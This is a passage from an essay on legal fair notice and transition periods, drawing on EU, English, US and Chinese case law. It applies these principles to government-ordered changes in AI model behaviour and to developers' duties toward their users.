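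*CNTA* (1975) came closer to creating a right to a transition. The Commission had compensated oilseed exporters for currency movements, then abolished the payments with almost no notice. Some exporters had already committed themselves to sales and paid deposits that they would lose if they withdrew. The Court held that even a prudent exporter might have relied on the payments and left the currency risk uncovered. Since no overriding public interest stood in the way, the Commission should have made transitional arrangements for these sales. It had to cover only exchange-rate losses, not the profit that exporters had hoped for. The company that sued eventually received nothing, because it had been paid in its own currency and so had no exchange-rate loss.

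### Reliance protection in China

China wrote a narrower protection into its Administrative Licensing Law, adopted in 2003. Under Article 8, officials may not change a valid licence on their own initiative, but they may change or withdraw it if the public interest requires it and either the underlying rules or the factual circumstances have changed substantially. If the holder loses property as a result, the government must compensate them in accordance with the law. Chinese lawyers call this principle reliance protection.

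Article 8 allows the policy to change and makes the state bear some of the cost. A restaurant whose licence covers its gas heaters might claim compensation if the city withdrew the licence, but one that merely expected the city to keep allowing heaters would have no claim under the article. Article 8 leaves the amount of compensation to other laws and gives licence holders no right to a transition period.

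In China, rules from central ministries and local governments normally take effect at least 30 days after publication. A rule can take effect sooner if it concerns national security, exchange rates or monetary policy, or if a delay would obstruct its implementation. Courts can't strike down these rules, but since 2015 they have been able to examine the lower-ranking policy documents behind an official decision and decline to rely on an unlawful one.

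### When is a transition period a legal duty?

A transition period is the time between a rule's adoption and the date people must start obeying it. The fixed minimum periods give people time to learn about a rule, but often not enough to replace equipment or renegotiate contracts.

| Place | Usual minimum | When the law may require more |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days for most substantive regulations, 60 for major ones | When another statute requires it. The agency must also consider serious reliance, but may decide against a longer transition |
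| England | A parliamentary convention of 21 days for many regulations, which is not a legal duty | When breaking a promise or dropping a settled practice without warning would be an abuse of power |
| European Union | The twentieth day after publication, unless the act sets another date | When prudent people have made commitments they can't undo and no overriding interest justifies an immediate change |
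| China | 30 days for ministry and local government rules | When another law requires it. For licences, Article 8 offers compensation instead of time |

A statute can specify in advance who must be protected when rules change. European law once required the Commission to take account of goods already in transit when it restricted fruit imports. In 1988 the Commission stopped issuing import licences for Chilean apples while a company called Sofrimport had a shipload at sea. The Court of Justice annulled the measure for goods in transit and ordered compensation. The existing requirement made Sofrimport's case much easier.

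Without such a provision, a long transition is mostly good practice rather than a legal requirement. The options that the Supreme Court listed for DACA were only suggestions, and an agency that examines reliance carefully may still choose an early date. Agencies have practical reasons to be more generous, because a phased start leaves fewer people with a serious complaint and makes the agency's reasoning easier to defend. Agencies can also exempt existing equipment or contracts, which lawyers call grandfathering. The café owner could then keep the old heaters until they broke but not buy any more.

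### The case for letting governments change their minds

Elections would mean little if a new government had to keep its predecessor's policies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Scalia's "F-Word" Opinion Good News for Obama?*, published on the day of the 2009 decision, pointed out that the ruling upheld a stricter Bush-era policy on swearing but could also help the new administration change policies. The rule that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one helps whichever party has just won.

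English judges have been equally reluctant to stop governments from changing policy. In 1983 the home secretary made parole much harder to get for people serving long sentences for violence or drug dealing. Two of the prisoners who sued had already moved to open prisons in the hope of an early release. The House of Lords decided in *Re Findlay* that the prisoners could expect only to have their cases considered individually under whatever lawful policy was in force. In 2006 another home secretary ended a discretionary scheme for compensating victims of miscarriages of justice, immediately and without consultation. The Court of Appeal allowed this too, in *Bhatt Murphy* (2008), because nobody had promised to keep the scheme or to consult before ending it, whereas the promise in *Coughlan* was made to eight named people.

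Protecting reliance can also entrench old choices. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent in *Regents* that an administration could now bind its successors by adopting an unlawful programme through a memo and waiting for people to depend on it. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority answered that the Department had to consider such reliance but could give it little or no weight. This describes the legal duty fairly but understates the practical effect. Court orders kept much of DACA running for most of the 33 months between Duke's memo and the judgment, and the Department then had to start again. A few more pages of reasoning in 2017 might have avoided some of that delay, although opponents would probably still have sued on other grounds.

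The legal scholar Louis Kaplow raised an economic objection in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). If the government always compensates or exempts people when rules change, they have less reason to prepare. A café owner who knows that a ban on gas heaters is likely should buy fewer of them, but guaranteed compensation removes the reason to do so. The EU's prudent trader test partly meets this objection because it does not protect people who ignored clear signs. Kaplow's argument is weaker when nobody could have predicted the change, or when the government itself encouraged the investment, as it did with Mulder's farm.

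Emergencies are the strongest reason to skip notice. A ministry that has found poison in a brand of baby food can't wait 30 days to ban it. Courts accept this, but they generally want evidence that the emergency was the real reason. In the GCHQ case, the House of Lords held that a bare reference to national security was not enough. Once they had evidence that security had motivated the decision, the Lords let ministers judge what security required.

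American courts review claims of good cause in a similar way, accepting some and rejecting others. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require Covid vaccination for many health workers without first taking comments, because waiting would have led to more deaths over the winter. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected an emergency rule from the Environmental Protection Agency that let a manufacturer pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke a pollution limit. The agency had announced the limit in 2001, and the only reason for urgency was that one company, Navistar, had failed to meet it in time. Navistar's competitors had spent money to comply, and the judges saw no reason to deny them a chance to comment.

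## What would fair notice and transition look like for a change in a model?

When a government changes the values a model must follow, it changes the rules for the developer, who then changes the model for its users. Administrative law provides a good deal of guidance on how a government should treat a developer, although no court seems to have applied it to retraining a model. How the developer should treat its users depends mostly on contracts, consumer law and the company's own promises.

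### How much time governments give

Governments already set deadlines that affect models, but they give the time to different people for different work.

| Rule | Time allowed | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| China's national standard, when new | 190 days from issue, 124 from online publication | The provider's whole system |
| China's reference methods, since then | A week for keywords, a month for test questions | The provider's lists |
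| US memo M-26-04, new contracts | None | Contract terms and the vendor's documents |
| M-26-04, agencies' policies | Three months | The agencies' own purchasing rules |
| M-26-04, existing contracts | Until the next extension at the latest, where practicable | Amended contracts |
| EU Digital Services Act, ChatGPT | Four months | Risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks |

China's weekly and monthly figures are limits on how old a company's lists may get, not notice periods. A subject may become sensitive without an order or a start date.

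The three months in M-26-04 were for agencies, not developers. Vought gave vendors no transition period for new contracts, although they had some warning because Trump had signed the underlying executive order 141 days earlier. But a vendor with an existing contract that an agency had just extended for a year could keep the old terms for most of that year if changing them sooner was impracticable.

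OpenAI's four months to comply began when the EU designated ChatGPT on August 31, 2026. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already disclosed enough users to qualify and that observers expected the decision. A prudent company would therefore have started preparing before the designation. The work may not involve retraining, since the law lets OpenAI choose how to reduce the risks it finds.

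Much less is known about how long it takes to change a model. A developer can add a keyword in minutes and rewrite a system prompt almost as fast, so a week is plenty for either. Training can also be quick. Zhu and colleagues retrained a whole 7-billion-parameter model in 3 hours and 35 minutes. Collecting examples and testing the result take longer. Perplexity, which had no regulator to satisfy, released its retrained R1 about a month after DeepSeek released the original. OpenAI writes its specification up to three months ahead of its models, and the company in Hangzhou needed months to pass the official Chinese test. China's draft rules of 2023 would have allowed three months for retraining.

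These figures describe different tasks, so they support only a rough estimate. One to four months looks realistic for retraining a large model on one narrow rule and testing it properly, and a week looks too short. A company that follows China's monthly schedule would also update its question bank about three times during three months of retraining, so the finished model is tested on questions that didn't exist when the work began.

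### What would be fair to the developer?

The principle of fair notice protected Fox and ABC from the new policy on swearing and nudity, and it would protect a chatbot company from a fine for answers its model gave before a ban. It also requires that the company be able to find out what the ban covers. For a term like "ideological dogmas", sample answers marked as compliant or violating might help more than an extra month to comply, because a developer who misread the term would spend that month training the model on the wrong interpretation. The regulator can publish these samples while keeping its test questions secret.

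The length of a fair transition depends on the kind of change. A filter can enforce much of a new ban immediately, so the medicines regulator could reasonably put its ban on dose answers into force within days and give developers some months to retrain their models. Reversing the ban takes longer, because models trained to refuse will still do so after the filter is removed, and adding the leaflet's text to the system prompt may overcome only some of those refusals.

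For the leaflet rule, the regulator might publish the order and sample answers on March 1, require developers to remove their filters and update their system prompts by March 15, and begin testing on July 1. Until July, it could tolerate a model that refuses to answer and links to the leaflet, but not one that gives a wrong dose, because a wrong dose is dangerous at any stage of retraining.

Regulators have good reason to be wary of requests for more time, since only the developer knows how long its retraining takes. Interim measures reduce the harm from waiting, and the regulator can ask for dated test results during retraining. Kaplow's objection to generous transitions also applies. If every company gets six months, none has much reason to keep a clean earlier version of its model or well-organised training data, which would let it retrain in two months.

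A developer's claim that it relied on the old rule will often be weak. A company that spent a year training its model to refuse has lost money, but it presumably knew that the regulator could change the rule. American vendors have seen federal policy on discrimination reverse within sixteen months, so they can't easily claim they expected it to stay the same.

Developers have better grounds for complaint about weights they have already published. If a new rule made a developer liable for copies it can no longer recall, the government would in effect be punishing a release that was legal at the time. It would be fairer to apply the rule to new releases and to the developer's own service. The Standardization Administration of China takes a middle course for models that run on a user's device, requiring providers to offer major updates and repeatedly remind users who have gone a long time without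 one.

### Does a developer owe its users what a government owes its citizens?

Administrative law doesn't generally bind a private company, even one with hundreds of millions of users. People who think a developer should still behave like a fair public body rely on several premises, some stronger than others.

One premise is that people can't switch to an alternative. Citizens have only one medicines regulator, whereas a user who dislikes a chatbot can try another. The premise is weak for ordinary product changes, though Replika's users could hardly take their companions with them. It is much stronger when a law applies to every chatbot in the country, because switching doesn't bring back an answer the law has removed.

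Another premise is that the developer has promised something. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats a public commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. But Pamela Coughlan and seven other patients had a specific promise about their home, while OpenAI addresses its specification to everybody and revises it regularly. Readers can reasonably expect OpenAI to keep a commitment while it stands and to be open about dropping it, but not to keep it forever. A user who has noticed that a chatbot usually answers questions about doses has no promise, and no chatbot has had a settled practice for as long as the twenty years in Unilever's case.

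The premise about harm is the strongest, because the nurse who checks only the syrup answers misses just as many new errors whether a ministry or a company caused the change. A warning would help her in either case and would take the developer little effort.

The analogy between a company and a public body fails on the purpose of their power. A public body has to use its powers for public ends, and courts can make it explain its decisions. A company may change its product to save money, and an American company can argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model says. It's hard to see why a company should have to consult users before each update or prove that the new version serves the public better.

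The analogy supports advance warning, and perhaps some time to adjust, but it gives little support for a right to keep the old behaviour. When a government orders the change, it should also do the consulting and give the reasons. The developer still has to tell users which answers are affected, because nobody else knows.

### What European law already requires

EU law directly entitles consumers to notice of some changes to digital services. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services supplied over a period of time. If a company changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it at the standard that the contract and the law require, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The company must also inform the consumer clearly and may not charge extra for the change.

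If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer can also end the contract free of charge. The company must describe the change, its date and this right "reasonably in advance" on a durable medium, such as an email. The consumer has 30 days to leave, counted from the notice or the change, whichever comes later. If a chatbot company sends the email on June 1 and changes the model on July 1, a subscriber can leave until July 31. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still conforms.

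The directive is technologically neutral, so it should cover chatbots that consumers pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data. It doesn't protect a nurse who uses a chatbot under her hospital's contract. It is unclear how far Article 19 applies to government-ordered changes. The company could argue that it is only keeping the service in conformity, because what consumers may expect under the directive depends partly on existing law. A subscriber who paid mainly for medical answers would probably disagree. The safest course for the company is to name changes in the law as a valid reason in its contract and send the notice anyway.

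The directive still appears to be in force. The consumer advice centre ECC Finland's guidance, *Digital content and services*, says vendors must inform consumers of updates. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would make digital contracts easier to cancel and give consumers the right to reach a human in customer service. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) mentions accompanying amendments to a different law, the Consumer Rights Directive, but none to Article 19. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on any of these changes.

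A separate law, Regulation 2019/1150, covers platforms and their business users. Article 3 requires an online intermediation service, such as a marketplace, to give business users at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and longer if they need to make technical adaptations. This notice period doesn't apply if a legal obligation forces the platform to act sooner, so a decree with immediate effect could remove it when businesses need it.

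The P2B Regulation probably doesn't help most companies that build products on a model. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) explains that an intermediation service has to connect businesses with consumers and have contracts with both. A developer that sells a hospital access to a model isn't connecting the hospital with anyone. A chatbot through which shops sell to users might qualify, but an AI agent that visits a shop's website and buys something there may have no contract with the shop. The Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't by itself bring it under Article 3, which applies only to intermediation services. Article 3 also covers changes to the terms, and a developer can change a model's answers without changing the terms.

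The Commission proposed repealing this regulation in November 2025, as part of a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced the member states' position on the package on October 21, 2026. Parliament had not adopted its own position four days later, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, so the regulation was still in force. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, support removing the parts that duplicate newer laws but warn that full repeal would leave gaps in businesses' protection.

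### Practical measures and what they cost

A dated change log is the easiest measure to provide. OpenAI keeps dated versions of its specification online, though it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about each one. These versions show what OpenAI wanted from its models at a given time, but not when a particular model changed. A patient whose chatbot stops discussing doses would need an entry that lists the date, the country, the subject, the legal order, and whether the developer changed a filter, the system prompt or the weights. The entry shouldn't include the filtered keywords, because that would help people get around the filter. American agencies may get something similar before the public does, because Vought instructs them in his memo to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features.

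In *Our approach to localization*, OpenAI promises to indicate in each response what type of information it has left out for legal reasons and why, and to identify any information it has added. The Oversight Board goes further, recommending a notice naming the jurisdiction and the restriction whenever law, company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure has influenced an answer. If companies carried them out, both measures would cover reframed answers as well as refusals.

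Knowing when to show the notice is difficult if the restriction was trained into the model's weights. A filter can attach a notice automatically whenever it applies a rule, but a trained restriction leaves no record of when it affected an answer. The model's own account is no substitute for that record, because its explanations were unreliable in the Board's tests. The developer could instead train a separate classifier to recognise the restricted subjects and add the notice. Some users would then see a notice on an answer that the law hadn't affected, but that error is tolerable if it only makes them check.

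Keeping the old version available costs more, because the developer has to reserve computing power for it and fix security problems in two models. But business customers need some overlap so that they can test their own products on the new version, and Article 19 gives companies a further reason to offer consumers an overlap. Under the leaflet rule, a version that refuses dose questions would break the law at home, so the developer could keep it only for customers abroad and for researchers who want to compare the two versions.

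Limiting a change to the country that requires it protects users elsewhere. Social media companies have done this for years by blocking a post in one country and leaving it up in others, and the Oversight Board regards this as a less restrictive way to comply with laws that violate human rights. For a chatbot, a separate filter for each country is fairly cheap, but separate weights are expensive because each version needs its own tests. If a company tested ten national versions with as many questions as China's reference methods require for one, it would have to check at least 16,000 answers after every update. Territorial limits also work only for restrictions the company knows about. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking, without any deliberate censorship, could explain many of the refusals it reports. Developers therefore also have to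 look for foreign speech laws that their models have picked up by accident.

Chinese providers must already offer a complaints channel and set a time limit for handling complaints, and American vendors must offer a channel to federal users. For users who find a model too restrictive, the channel is useful only if somebody checks what the law requires. The developer may be able to fix a chatbot that refuses a question about worming tablets for a dog, but if it refuses one about paracetamol because of the ban, the developer can only send the complaint on to the regulator.

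As of 2026, there is little public information about how AI developers deal with governments. Meta, Google and X publish figures on government requests to remove content from their older services. The Oversight Board finds it unclear what principles AI companies follow. It wants them to disclose government requests, publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights, and document these risks for business customers, whose products inherit a model's restrictions. The Board's advice can have an effect. After the Board recommended it, Meta started telling users whether a post was removed because of a government request.

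### When a developer thinks the rule is unjust

The case for obeying the law starts with the fact that nobody elected the developer. People disagree about medicine, history and discrimination, and a law settles what everyone has to do while they go on arguing. A company that follows only the rules it likes substitutes its own judgment for the voters', and with a popular chatbot it does so for millions of people. OpenAI makes a related argument about users' instructions, saying that if it trained models to obey only those it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The case for obeying is strongest when the public could comment on the rule, a court can review it and the next elected government can change it.

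It is much weaker when the rule stops people from criticising those in power, because criticism helps keep a government accountable. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should obey the law wherever they operate, but where it conflicts with human rights they should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights" (Principle 23). The Guiding Principles aren't binding, but they draw on treaties that are, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information. The UN committee that interprets the covenant considers it incompatible with laws that punish criticism of the government. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so a Chinese developer can't rely on it in court.

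By this standard, a developer who thinks the ban on dose answers is unwise should obey it and argue for a change, since a regulator can reasonably worry about overdoses. The same reasoning does not apply to an order to deny that a massacre took place. In either case, the developer can comply fully, comply only in the country that issued the order, contest the order or withdraw.

DeepSeek, which helped draft the Chinese standard, complies with it fully. This keeps the company in business and its staff out of trouble, but its published weights also carry the restrictions to users abroad, whose own laws don't impose them.

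OpenAI has chosen local compliance in the United Arab Emirates. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version for the country's government, tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, published by The Decoder, adds that the global ChatGPT would stay available there, but would be adapted to local law and show a notice when content violates it. One source said the country wanted the chatbot to express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise that localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Local compliance keeps one country's rules from affecting users elsewhere,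 but it doesn't help the people who live under those rules.

The clearest examples of contesting and withdrawing come from search engines. France's data protection authority ordered Google to remove certain links about individuals from its results worldwide and fined it €100,000 when it removed them only in Europe. Google went to court, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require worldwide removal, though Google still had to remove the links within the EU. A developer can contest an order like this only where courts are independent enough to rule against the government, and it may have to obey while the case continues.

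Google also withdrew from censored search in China. In 2006 it had opened a Chinese site that left out banned results and told users when it did. In January 2010, after a cyberattack, it announced that it would stop censoring, and in March it began sending users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The government's own filters still blocked many results for users on the mainland, and most Chinese users ended up with domestic search engines that censored as required. An AI developer that has published its weights can't withdraw as completely, because copies of the model remain in use after it closes its service.
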